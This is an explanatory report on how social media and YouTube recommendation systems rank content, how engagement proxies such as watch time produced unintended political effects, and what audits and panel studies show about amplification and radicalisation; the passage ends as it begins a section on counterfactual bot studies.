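# Unintended political effects of recommendation systems, and why their designers overlooked them

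## How a recommendation system decides what to show

A recommendation system is software that chooses and orders items for each user by predicting how that user will respond to them. Amazon launched the first widely known large one in the late 1990s to suggest products, and Netflix followed in 2000 with one for films. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Such systems now fill the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X (Twitter until 2023) and pick the videos that YouTube offers next. Their builders had modest aims, such as finding a video someone would enjoy or putting friends' posts in a useful order. Critics have since blamed several of these systems for political effects, including harsher messages from political parties, ethnic violence in Myanmar and an annulled presidential election in Romania. The evidence on how far the systems are to blame is hard to interpret without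 some idea of how they work.

Some selection is unavoidable. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, cites a figure that by 2016, before Instagram began ranking its feed, users were missing 70 per cent of the posts in it. A chronological feed also selects, because it shows the newest posts from followed accounts first and pushes down those that arrived while the user was asleep.

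### From a pool of posts to a feed

Every large platform follows much the same steps, which X (2026) describes in the documentation published with its code. When a user opens the app, the software gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from elsewhere on the platform that resemble what the user has responded to before. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026), who rebuilt the system from its published code, report that this pool of candidates held about 1,500 posts in the 2023 version, roughly half of them from followed accounts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts and anything from an account the user has blocked.

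Next, a model estimates how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining post, from liking and replying to muting the author or reporting the post. The software combines the fifteen probabilities into one score and lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly. It then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top ones, and a last filter removes spam, gore and deleted posts before the user sees the rest. The system records what the user does next, even if they do nothing, and engineers train the next version of the model on that record.

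The model predicts how a user will respond to a post from how similar users responded to similar posts, and it judges similarity mainly from past behaviour. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, and skips half the videos, leaves a record of more than half a million responses. Even with this much data, the predictions for any one person are poor. Users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. The systems are much better at finding posts that will do well with a large audience or a particular niche.

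The system bases its predictions on a user's history, which its earlier recommendations helped shape. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a feedback loop. A user who is shown more political posts has more chances to respond to politics, and the system then treats those responses as signs of interest in it.

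### The score

The usual way to combine the predictions is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, for example a like, and *w*₁ is the number of points the platform gives that action. Actions such as blocking or reporting have negative weights. Variants exist, and YouTube long ranked by expected watch time instead, but the sum describes most cases.

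Li and Gao point out that the probabilities are forecasts, whereas the weights are the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. Engineers can check a forecast against what users did, but no such check exists for a weight. In 2023 Twitter gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1 and a like 0.5, so one reply counted as much as 27 likes. By August 2026 X had cut the weight of a reply to 5. Companies change these numbers often enough that Twitter kept them in a separate file from the code, as Narayanan noted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* (2023).

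An invented example shows how much they can matter. A user might see either a friend's holiday photo or a post attacking a politician, and the model has made its forecasts for both.

| | Like | Comment | Share | Score with weights 1, 1, 1 | Score with weights 1, 15, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 0.275 |
| Political attack | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.110 | 0.75 |

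With equal weights the photo wins narrowly. With weights of 1 for a like, 15 for a comment and 5 for a share, the photo scores 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.025 = 0.275 and the attack scores 0.05 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.75, so the attack wins easily. The user is the same person in both columns and the forecasts are identical. Nobody chose politics. Somebody decided that a comment was worth fifteen likes, perhaps because comments looked like a sign of friends in conversation, and that put the attack on top. It would not have taken so large a number, either: with likes and shares left at 1, the attack overtakes the photo once a comment is worth more than about 1.17. (Facebook's actual weights from 2018 also put comments and reshares far above likes.)

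Better weights alone may not be enough, because the form of the ranking formula also seems to matter. When a formula adds up weighted predictions, a high chance of one reaction can always make up for a low chance of another, whatever the weights. Li and Gao simulated X's ranking on posts from the 2024 US election and tried 2,083 sets of weights, aiming to reduce the exposure advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sites. About three quarters of the sets increased that advantage. A rule that held a post back unless the model predicted enough replies and quotations reduced it. Because this was a simulation and measured only the reputation of the linked site, it cannot establish what would happen on the live service.

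A post's audience does not necessarily grow in proportion to its score, because each extra viewer may pass the post on. When Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four, their reach could have grown by less than that or by more. In Narayanan's small simulation of a post spreading through a network, cutting each user's chance of seeing the post by 10 per cent made almost no difference to its reach, while a cut of 20 per cent reduced it tenfold.

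### What "narrow" means

These systems only predict how users will respond. They contain no representation of an election as something that can be fair or unfair, or of violence as something that happens to people. They may well pick up a pattern that a human would label "politics". Netflix users once complained that the service seemed to match film thumbnails to their race. Netflix had never asked users for their race, but patterns in viewing history were enough to produce the effect. The systems use such patterns only to predict the next click. In Narayanan's words, the algorithms "don't have common sense". They apply the same optimisation to dance videos, health advice and campaign speeches.

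When a platform accounts for harm, its engineers have usually added a separate component to do so. X's filter for violence and gore is not part of the score and runs after posts are sorted. Some platforms also use a classifier to estimate whether a post is hate speech, and lower its rank accordingly. These components catch the harms their designers anticipated, in the languages and places they were built for. Outsiders can rarely inspect them. When X published its ranking code in August 2026, it withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

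### Engagement as a proxy

Engagement means recorded user actions, such as clicks, watch time, likes, comments and shares. Companies use it as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want, which is users who are content enough to come back and advertisers who pay to reach them. Those goals don't help a system choose which post to show a particular person, because no one can trace a user's decision to leave next year to a single post. The system can measure engagement within seconds for every post.

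A proxy can be quite good on average and still fail once a system optimises it. Suppose that people mostly engage with what they enjoy. A ranking system searches a huge pool for the posts with the highest predicted engagement, and those include posts that draw a reaction for some other reason, such as anger, morbid curiosity or a misleading headline. Advertisements featuring earwax and toenail fungus seem to succeed this way. Clicks on advertisements are so rare that a click from one curious person in a thousand counts as a good result, and the data do not record the people who were repelled. Publishers then notice what does well and make more of it, which changes the pool. This supply effect will be important in the political cases.

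*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal values that 715 American users of X reported with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts that people followed posted material broadly in line with their values, but the ranking tended to favour the posts among these that were out of line. Users liked and reposted posts that matched their values fairly well. The posts they replied to hardly matched, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative (−0.07), which fits with people replying to posts because they find them infuriating. The engagement data are thin (961 actions by 149 people), and the researchers have not yet tested whether replies cause the mismatch between the ranking and users' values.

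Their finding is in tension with Li and Gao's proposal to reward posts that attract replies, on the grounds that a reply is a sign of thought. Both may be partly right, since an angry reply takes effort to write. But for political posts, effort looks like a poor guide to approval, and a formula that gives replies a high positive weight treats arguing with a post as recommending it.

Platforms survey users about what they want to see and feed the answers into their rankings. But they get far fewer answers than clicks, and what people say does not always predict what they do, which is why economists have traditionally trusted behaviour over stated preference. Ranking by stated preference also has a political drawback. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) found that ranking tweets by what users said they wanted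 reduced angry and partisan material but might also have given people more of what they already agreed with.

### Amplification needs a baseline

A system amplifies some kind of content when it gives that content more exposure than it would have had otherwise, so any measure of amplification depends on what the system is compared with. Suppose a user follows accounts that devote 10 per cent of their posts to politics, has a ranked feed that is 20 per cent political, and clicks on political posts 30 per cent of the time. It is correct to say both that the ranking doubled the user's exposure to politics relative to a chronological feed and that it cut that exposure by a third relative to the user's own clicks.

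Research on X most often uses the chronological feed as its baseline. Morosini and colleagues, for example, ran 1,120 automated accounts there after the 2024 US election and compared each account's ranked feed with its chronological one. This comparison holds constant whom the user follows, but X's ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a difference between the feeds may come from the wider pool of posts as well as from the sorting. Epstein and colleagues avoided this problem by looking only at posts from followed accounts. Milli and colleagues point out that if a ranked feed contains more emotional posts than the chronological one, the system may be exploiting a reflex or finding what the user would deliberately choose if given a way to. They therefore asked users about each tweet, and found that people did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had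 selected. The chronological feed is not neutral either, since it too favours accounts that already have a large following.

Whether a recommender appears to amplify certain material depends on the baseline. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compares recommendations of items with content warnings, such as gore, with each user's own history. On one of its datasets, a list of the most popular items amplified such material most, while one personalised method recommended less of it than users had already chosen. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West, 2023) uses consumption without a recommender as its baseline. When its simulated users chose items according to their own preferences, they consumed extreme topics less with recommendations than without them.

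That simulation affects how to interpret a sock-puppet audit, in which automated accounts imitate users and record what the system recommends. A script that clicks on whatever comes first may reach material that a real person would have skipped. The audit still shows what the system offers to an account that behaves in a given way, though not how many people behave like that. Critics of automated audits are therefore too sweeping when they hold, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports, that one cannot say the algorithm amplifies anything without controlling for user behaviour.

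### Shown, changed, known

Arguments about these systems tend to confuse what a system showed people, how that exposure changed people or institutions, and what the system's makers knew at the time. Each question needs its own kind of evidence.

Audits and platform logs can establish what a system showed, but what it showed may not have changed readers' opinions. A feed may contain twice as much hostile political material as its chronological counterpart, yet its readers may skim that material, disbelieve it, or already agree with it.

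Finding out what changed normally takes an experiment that gives some users a different feed and later compares their views with everyone else's. Companies constantly run such comparisons, called A/B tests, though mostly to measure engagement. The method relies on each user's behaviour being independent of everyone else's, and Narayanan argues that harms to society as a whole break that assumption. If a new ranking leads parties to publish harsher posts, users in both groups live with the harsher politics, so the measured difference between them may be close to zero even where the effect on the country is large. A null result from a field experiment is therefore good evidence about a feed's direct effect on its reader during the test, but much weaker evidence about effects on parties, newspapers or elections.

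Internal documents, testimony and records of outside warnings are the main sources for who at a company knew what, and when. A memo that predicts harm shows that the company had the prediction, but other evidence is needed to establish whether the harm occurred and whether the ranking caused it. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's ranking comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021.

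## YouTube's watch-time system, 2012 to 2019

YouTube, which Google bought in 2006, began building its recommendation system in 2008. At that time the homepage showed everybody the same popular videos, which few people watched, and most viewers came through searches or links on other sites. In *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post for YouTube, Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who has worked on the system for more than a decade, wrote that the homepage had offered sports and music to people who came for cooking. By 2018 critics were accusing the recommendation system of leading viewers to white supremacists and Holocaust deniers. They blamed YouTube's decision to design it to maximise watch time.

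### From views to minutes

Early versions of YouTube's recommendation system favoured videos that got views, so a click counted in a video's favour even if the viewer didn't find what they wanted. Uploaders responded with misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for footage of a Wimbledon match, who clicks on one promising title after another and each time finds somebody in a bedroom talking about the match.

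In 2012 YouTube began using watch time, the amount of time people spend watching, to choose which videos to suggest. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told uploaders that it would now suggest videos that lengthened the whole visit, counting both the next video and whatever the viewer watched after it. The company reasoned that more viewing was a sign that people were happier with what they had found. It also expected more viewing to bring uploaders more engaged audiences and more chances to earn money, and to help YouTube catch up with television, which the average household watched for several hours a day.

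Goodrow recalls that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but YouTube kept the change. The new ranking was better at discouraging clickbait, because viewers who feel tricked tend to leave. The weak point was the assumption that people who watched for longer were happier, since YouTube's post offered no separate measure of happiness. Its evidence that the new ranking worked was that people were watching for longer, which the engineers had designed the ranking to achieve.

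### A billion hours a day

YouTube then set a goal of one billion hours of viewing a day. *YouTube executive pressed about 1-billion-hour watch time goal at Calif. trial* (Dinzeo, 2026) dates the goal to 2013, with a deadline at the end of 2016. *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant* (Bergen, 2019), a Bloomberg investigation also carried by the Daily Herald, ties it to the 2012 switch. Viewers were then watching about four billion hours a month, or some 130 million a day, so the goal required more than a sevenfold increase.

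When Susan Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, YouTube was a third of the way to its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. She later said the goal had given the technical staff "a North Star". YouTube reached the goal in October 2016. By 2019, recommendations accounted for about 700 million of the billion daily hours, according to the Boston public radio station WBUR (2019). A former senior manager told Bergen that staff had been too absorbed in hitting their targets to look beyond them, and that they rarely discussed misinformation and political extremism before the 2016 US election.

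### The 2016 model

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, published in autumn 2016 by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, described the system that YouTube had been using since the previous year. The system had two stages because no careful model could score millions of videos in the tens of milliseconds available.

The first stage, candidate generation, narrows millions of videos to a few hundred. A neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples by adjusting many internal values) converts the user's recent watches and searches, location, device, age and gender into a list of numbers that represents the user. Every video has a list of the same length, and the software picks the videos whose lists best match the user's. Engineers train the network to predict which video a user will watch next, and they treat a completed video as the correct answer.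 They use viewing records because these are orders of magnitude more plentiful than thumbs-up or survey answers.

One training choice is relevant to the later accusations. Covington and colleagues trained the network to predict a user's next video from earlier ones only. This worked much better than hiding a random video from the user's history and having the network guess it from the rest, because people often watch in a certain order, starting with the best-known artists in a genre and moving on to smaller niches. A network that learns this order will recommend the niche next. The engineers were writing about entertainment and did not examine political videos, but the method would presumably learn the same movement from mainstream to niche in politics if enough viewers made it.

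The second stage ranks the few hundred candidates by expected watch time. It uses a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds that something happens. Suppose YouTube shows a video's thumbnail 100 times (100 impressions), 10 people click, and those 10 watch for 40 minutes between them. The ordinary odds of a click are 10 clicks to 90 non-clicks, or 0.11. In the weighted version, each click counts for as many units as the minutes it led to, while each ignored impression still counts for one:

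odds = 40 / (100 − 10) = 40/90 ≈ 0.44

What the engineers want to know is the expected watch time per impression, which is 40/100 = 0.40 minutes. The two numbers are close, for a reason that *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (2022) sets out in an appendix. With *N* impressions, *k* clicks and *T* minutes watched in total,

odds = *T* / (*N* − *k*) = (*T*/*N*) / (1 − *k*/*N*)

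The odds are therefore the expected watch time divided by the share of impressions that nobody clicked, here 0.40/0.90, or 0.444. The error shrinks as clicks become rarer. At a click rate of 1 per cent, roughly the figure the appendix assumes for YouTube, the same 40 minutes would give odds of 40/99, or 0.404.

Three invented videos, each with 100 impressions, show how the switch from clicks to minutes changes the order.

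| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Expected minutes per impression | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.125 |
| Ordinary news clip | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Long film about a conspiracy | 4 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Ranking by watch time instead of clicks moves the video with the misleading thumbnail from first place to last, and the film from last to first. This gets rid of the clickbait, as YouTube intended, but it also promotes a film that 96 people in 100 ignored, because the other four kept watching. A long astronomy lecture with the same figures would rank just as high. As YouTube warned uploaders in 2012, length alone doesn't guarantee a high ranking, since a dull long video loses its audience, but the formula favours videos that can hold a few people for a long time.

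### What the formula leaves out

The published model does not represent whether a video is true, and it represents topic only indirectly. Covington and colleagues complained that video descriptions were badly structured and followed no clear scheme of subjects, and their network grouped videos largely by who watched them. The model also leaves out effects on anyone except the viewer. If a parent watches a 40-minute film against the measles vaccine, the system records 40 minutes of viewing but nothing about the effect on other children in their child's class.

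The engineers knew that watch time was a proxy. They wrote that they rarely knew for certain whether users were satisfied and had to rely on noisy signals. They also wrote that a recommender solves a substitute problem, and that the choice of substitute strongly affects results in live tests. But those tests measured engagement, so they could show whether a model kept people watching but not whether it did so by recommending false videos.

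The engineers did not choose the objective. When Covington was asked at a conference in March 2017 how his team decided what to aim for, he called it "kind of a product decision", meaning that another division chose the metric and the engineers worked to increase it.

### Chaslot and Tufekci

The first critic to become widely known was Guillaume Chaslot, a programmer who spent three years at Google and, by his own account, worked on YouTube's recommender in 2010 and 2011. He told the Columbia Journalism Review that the videos it promoted were often inaccurate reports from dubious sources. *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube* (Ingram, 2018) reports his claim that he proposed fixes and was told that what mattered was how long people watched. Google dismissed him in 2013, citing his job performance, but Chaslot maintains that the real reason was that he had pushed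 too hard for changes. If he raised the problem while working on the recommender, his warning came before the public switch to watch time, but the evidence for what he said and when is mainly his own later account.

Before the 2016 election, Chaslot wrote a program that recorded which videos YouTube recommended most. Whether it began with a video favouring Hillary Clinton or one favouring Donald Trump, it was many times more likely to end at a pro-Trump video. This does not establish that the ranking itself favoured Trump, because pro-Trump videos may have been more numerous or more popular.

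Zeynep Tufekci, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, brought the criticism to a wide audience in March 2018. While checking quotations in videos of Trump rallies, she noticed that YouTube had begun to play white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial videos for her. She opened a second account and watched videos of Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and the recommendations moved towards left-wing conspiracy theories, including claims that the US government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons, and videos about vegetarianism led to videos about veganism. In *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer*, Tufekci (2018) argued that Google earns more the longer people stay, and that the software recommended material more extreme than what they started with because it kept them watching. She did not suspect that engineers had planned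 this.

Her evidence was thin, as she partly conceded when she complained that Google would not share data. Morris (2018), in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, called the exercise unscientific but noted that a Wall Street Journal investigation had reached similar conclusions. Chaslot had helped with that investigation, so it was less independent than it looked. A system could move from jogging to ultramarathons because extreme videos hold attention, as she thought. It could equally have learned that people who like a subject go on to more specialised material, the pattern Covington and colleagues described for music. The second explanation doesn't require viewers to have a general appetite for extreme videos, though the recommendations that follow a video of a political rally may be much the same. Researchers only later studied whether such recommendations changed anyone's politics.

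### Proposals inside the company

Bergen spoke to more than twenty people who worked at YouTube or had recently left. Most were anonymous, so much of the account is hard to check, but Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer at Google, gave his name. Before he left in 2016, he had proposed that YouTube keep videos that came close to breaking its rules but stop recommending them. He reasoned that people acting in bad faith quickly learn what a rule allows and then stay just within it. The head of YouTube policy turned the proposal down.

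Technical difficulty is an unlikely explanation for the refusal. According to Goodrow, YouTube had been using classifiers to keep racy and violent videos out of recommendations since 2011, and in 2015 it had demoted sensational tabloid material on the homepage. Micah Schaffer, who wrote the site's early policies, told Bergen that even earlier, when videos praising anorexia became more common, moderators removed some, put age limits on others and cut others from recommendations. Zunger was asking the company to apply an existing tool to content that was harder to define and more likely to cause a political dispute.

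Other employees tried to establish how large the problem was. One wanted to track the popularity of troubling videos in a spreadsheet. Around early 2018, another grouped videos from the "alt-right", a loose far-right movement, into a hypothetical YouTube category and found that its engagement ranked alongside that of music, sport and gaming. A person familiar with the executive team told Bergen that they did not recall seeing the exercise. Managers had also heard the concern at a staff meeting three days after the 2016 election, when an employee pointed out that Breitbart News and Infowars, outlets known for provocation, dominated the most-watched election videos. People at the company discussed this widely, but YouTube did not immediately change its policy.

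YouTube's managers were then dealing with uploaders who were unhappy about their pay. They proposed a plan called Project Bean, which would have paid uploaders according to how many people watched their videos and for how long, whether or not the videos carried advertisements. Engineers worked on it for at least a year. One person involved thought it would have made Alex Jones, the conspiracy theorist who ran Infowars, one of the best-paid people on the site. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, rejected the plan in October 2017. Two of Bergen's sources said this was partly because he feared it would feed people more of what they already believed, while a third said the worry was that it would complicate payments. If the first two are right, Pichai had foreseen a social effect of paying for engagement while YouTube was still ranking videos largely by engagement.

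A former executive told Bergen that lawyers had also advised staff outside moderation not to search for questionable videos, because knowing about them could weaken YouTube's legal position. The executive said the lawyers gave this advice verbally, never in writing.

### YouTube's reply

YouTube disputed that it put engagement above everything else. A spokeswoman said that the company had added a measure of "social responsibility" to its recommendations in late 2016, based on shares, likes and dislikes, and that since 2017 it had also used satisfaction surveys, which received millions of responses a week. She added that "generally extreme content does not perform well on the platform". Gizmodo's *YouTube Says 'Extreme' Videos Don't Do Well* called this claim strange.

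Goodrow later wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline content, videos that come close to breaking its rules, was more engaging on average than other content. Flat-earth videos, for example, get far fewer views on average than videos that say the earth is round. He added that most people surveyed did not want borderline content, and that YouTube loses money when people watch it because many advertisers avoid it. When the company demoted tabloid-style videos, he wrote, total watch time rose by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months.

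The last figure counts against the idea that outrage is always good for business, although it concerns tabloid content and not political extremism. Goodrow also says that uploads claiming the earth is flat far outnumber those that say it is round, so a low average per video is compatible with a large total. That could reconcile YouTube's claim with the employee's finding about the alt-right category, which counted total engagement. A personalised system also matches videos to the viewers likely to watch them, rather than ranking by average appeal, so a video that bores nearly everyone can still be the one a small group would watch longest. YouTube's reply is therefore relevant to whether extremism was good for business overall, but it does not settle what the system offered to the viewers most likely to accept extremist videos.

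### The 2019 change

On 25 January 2019, a day after BuzzFeed published a feature on where YouTube's recommendations led (Kelleher 2019, *Up Next*), YouTube announced much the same policy that Zunger had proposed. In *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube*, it said it would recommend fewer borderline videos and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were false miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and plainly false accounts of historical events such as the September 11 attacks. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube expected the policy to affect less than 1 per cent of its content.

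Watch time doesn't show whether a video is borderline, so YouTube had to rely on people to judge. Outside evaluators rate a sample of videos using public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and doctors assess medical claims. Engineers then train a model to predict the ratings, and the system demotes videos the model identifies as borderline.

By June 2019 the watch time that such videos got from recommendations in the United States had fallen by more than half, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate*. In December YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* put the average fall at 70 per cent, after more than thirty changes. That figure compares the four weeks from 17 September to 14 October with January.

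A fall of that size shows that the ranking had been responsible for much of this viewing and that YouTube could reduce it within months once it decided to. The figure covers only recommendations to people who did not subscribe to the channel, and leaves out subscribers, searches and links from other sites. YouTube also decided what counted as borderline, and it gave a percentage without the underlying hours. It said such content made up a fraction of 1 per cent of US viewing, less than meditation videos. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, even a tenth of 1 per cent would be a million hours a day. YouTube later extended the change to other English-speaking markets, such as Britain and South Africa, and then began on Brazil, France, Germany and others. The change covered every market only by March 2021, according to YouTube's leaflet *How YouTube recommends videos*.

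### Satisfaction as the new objective

YouTube was revising the main objective at the same time. Fortune (2019) reported in April that the company planned to measure "quality watch time" but had not decided how. By 2021 Goodrow was describing "valued watchtime". YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as valued only if they give it four or five. Because few people answer, a model predicts how everyone else would have rated the video, and engineers check it against answers withheld from its training.

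Viewers who stayed up late watching rubbish can now say so, which addresses part of the problem that watch time created. But Goodrow acknowledges that a person may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat, and gives this as the reason YouTube lets its judgements of quality overrule the other signals. Satisfaction still reflects only the viewer's experience, so YouTube has to account for harm to others through a separate rule.

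YouTube's current help page, *YouTube's Recommendation System*, describes the algorithm's two goals as helping each viewer find videos they want to watch and maximising "long-term viewer satisfaction". In 2025 Search Engine Journal quoted Todd Beaupré, who leads growth and discovery at YouTube, as saying that the company tries to understand how viewers feel as well as what they do. On another current page, *Recommendations*, YouTube says it also considers a channel's reputation and quality, and promotes high-quality sources on news, medicine and science. The page does not mention the borderline policy, though that is no evidence that YouTube has dropped it.

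In February 2026, a lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal in a Los Angeles trial over harm to a child user. "YouTube is not designed to maximize time," he replied, according to Channels TV's *YouTube Exec Says Goal Was Viewer Value Not Addiction* (2026). The jury found YouTube and Meta negligent, and YouTube has appealed, Fortune (2026) reports. Goodrow's answer matches YouTube's published aims in 2026 but is hard to reconcile with what the company told uploaders in 2012. In a September 2026 interview that PPC Land covered, Beaupré said that no single metric is a good measure of value and that the weight of each signal varies by person, device and moment. He gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight the system still gives to watch time.

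## Did YouTube's recommendations radicalise viewers?

Tufekci's article made YouTube the standard example of a recommender that radicalises people, meaning one that moves them towards extreme political views or groups. For that to happen, the recommendations would have to lead towards extreme videos, viewers would have to follow them, and the videos would have to change viewers' minds. Researchers have since tested each step, mostly on Americans and mostly after YouTube began demoting borderline videos in January 2019. They have found slanted recommendations and a committed audience for extremist channels, but little evidence that the recommender created that audience. However, the evidence from before 2019 is thin.

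### Commenters who moved towards the alt-right

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) provided the strongest early evidence for the claim that YouTube's recommendations radicalised viewers. The researchers sorted 349 channels into four groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web", a loose set of academics and podcast hosts, discussed subjects such as race and IQ without necessarily endorsing extreme views. "Alt-lite" channels denied supporting white supremacy but entertained its ideas, while alt-right channels promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate. Large media channels served as a comparison. The researchers could not see who watched what, so they tracked users through 72 million public comments.

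"Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube" tracked people who in 2017 had commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or alt-lite videos. About 12 per cent of those who could still be traced, more than 60,000 people, went on to comment on an alt-right video. About 5 per cent of people who had commented only on the media channels did the same. Roughly 40 per cent of those who commented on alt-right videos in 2018 had once commented only on the two milder groups.

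This is good evidence that part of the alt-right's audience came from milder channels. Hostile comments seem to be rare, since the researchers read 900 comments and found only five that criticised the video. The comments are much weaker evidence of why people moved. Someone who discovered an alt-right speaker through a podcast interview, a friend or another website would leave the same pattern of comments as someone who followed a recommendation. The analysis also tracks only movement towards the alt-right, so it doesn't count people who lost interest and left.

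To study the recommender itself, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues collected more than two million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a viewer who clicks on them at random. At the time, YouTube recommended whole channels as well as single videos. Starting from an alt-lite channel and following five channel recommendations, the simulated viewer came across an alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations the rate was about once in 2,000, even though the simulation ignored the many recommendations that led outside the sample. The recommendations were for a viewer with no history and were collected months after YouTube had changed its policy, so we can't tell from them what YouTube had recommended to the commenters of 2017. The researchers declined to make bold claims about the algorithm's role.

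### What YouTube offered automated accounts

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 automated accounts, or "sock puppets", to simulate viewers with a watch history. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, ranging from very left-wing to very right-wing. The researchers then recorded the account's homepage and had it follow the "up next" suggestion 20 times.

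To place a video politically, they looked at the people who had tweeted it and counted how many well-known left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) figures those people followed:

slant = (*R* − *L*) / (*R* + *L*)

A video with a count of 80 on the right and 20 on the left had a slant of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6, just enough to be classed as very right-wing.

The homepage mostly showed the accounts videos that matched their existing slant. The first video was very right-wing 65.5 per cent of the time for very right-wing accounts, and very left-wing 58 per cent of the time for very left-wing ones. As the accounts followed the recommendations, the videos became only slightly more extreme, with the average slant moving from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing ones. A 2022 preprint of the audit, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, had described the recommendations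 as "increasingly radical", but the published version reports no meaningful increase in extremity.

A second measure gives more support to the critics. Haroon and colleagues took lists of channels that earlier researchers had labelled as radical, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic, and counted how often YouTube recommended them. These channels made up 1.2 per cent of recommendations at the first step and 2.5 per cent at the tenth, after which their share fell. About 36 per cent of the accounts received at least one such recommendation, including 32 per cent of the centrist accounts, although none had watched these channels in training. However, the lists are broad and include white nationalists and followers of QAnon, a pro-Trump conspiracy movement, as well as socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web.

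The accounts' viewing was also unusual, since they watched only politics in training and then followed every recommendation. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content*, which covers 23 studies, concludes that the recommender "can facilitate pathways to problematic content". That seems right about what is available to a willing viewer, but finding out how many viewers take such a path requires records of real people.

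### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) uses the largest set of such records. Nielsen, an audience-measurement company, logged the desktop browsing of a panel of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. This period includes three years before YouTube changed its policy.

News made up 11 per cent of viewing, and most of it came from mainstream sources. In an average month, about 0.05 per cent of users had a news diet dominated by far-right channels. The far right's share of all viewing time rose from 0.17 per cent in 2016 to 0.30 per cent in 2019 while its number of viewers fell slightly, so the growth came from viewers watching more of it. Even so, an estimated 335,000 Americans watched at least one far-right video in an average month.

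Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that long YouTube sessions did not tend to end with more extreme videos than they began with. Such a trend would be likely if recommendations drew people towards extremes. People who watched far-right videos on YouTube also tended to read far-right material on other websites, which suggests that they were already interested in it.

Recommendations still led to much of this viewing. In the panel study reported in the 2022 preprint, 8.5 per cent of views of extreme videos came from the homepage and 31.8 per cent from recommendations beside other videos, about 40 per cent in total. Recommendations accounted for about 70 per cent of all viewing on YouTube, so extreme videos seem to have depended on them less than most videos did, though the two figures measure different things. The study also recorded only what people clicked on. Its data cannot show how often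 people ignored extreme videos that YouTube offered, or what they would have watched without any recommendations.

In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Annie Chen and colleagues (2023) combined browsing records with a national survey that covered some of the viewers' opinions. Well under 1 per cent of participants accounted for about four fifths of the time spent on extremist channels. These heavy viewers had already scored high for resentment towards women and racial minorities. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw recommendations for the channels' videos. In an earlier report from the same project, 9.2 per cent of 915 people had watched a video from an extremist channel, but fewer than 1 per cent of the recommendations that people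 followed led to one.

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, point out that this evidence is incomplete because a recommendation may have introduced some of these people to a channel before they subscribed to it.

### Counterfactual bots

Records of real people's viewing reflect both their tastes and the recommender's influence, and automated accounts have no tastes of their own. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined the two methods to separate taste from influence in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

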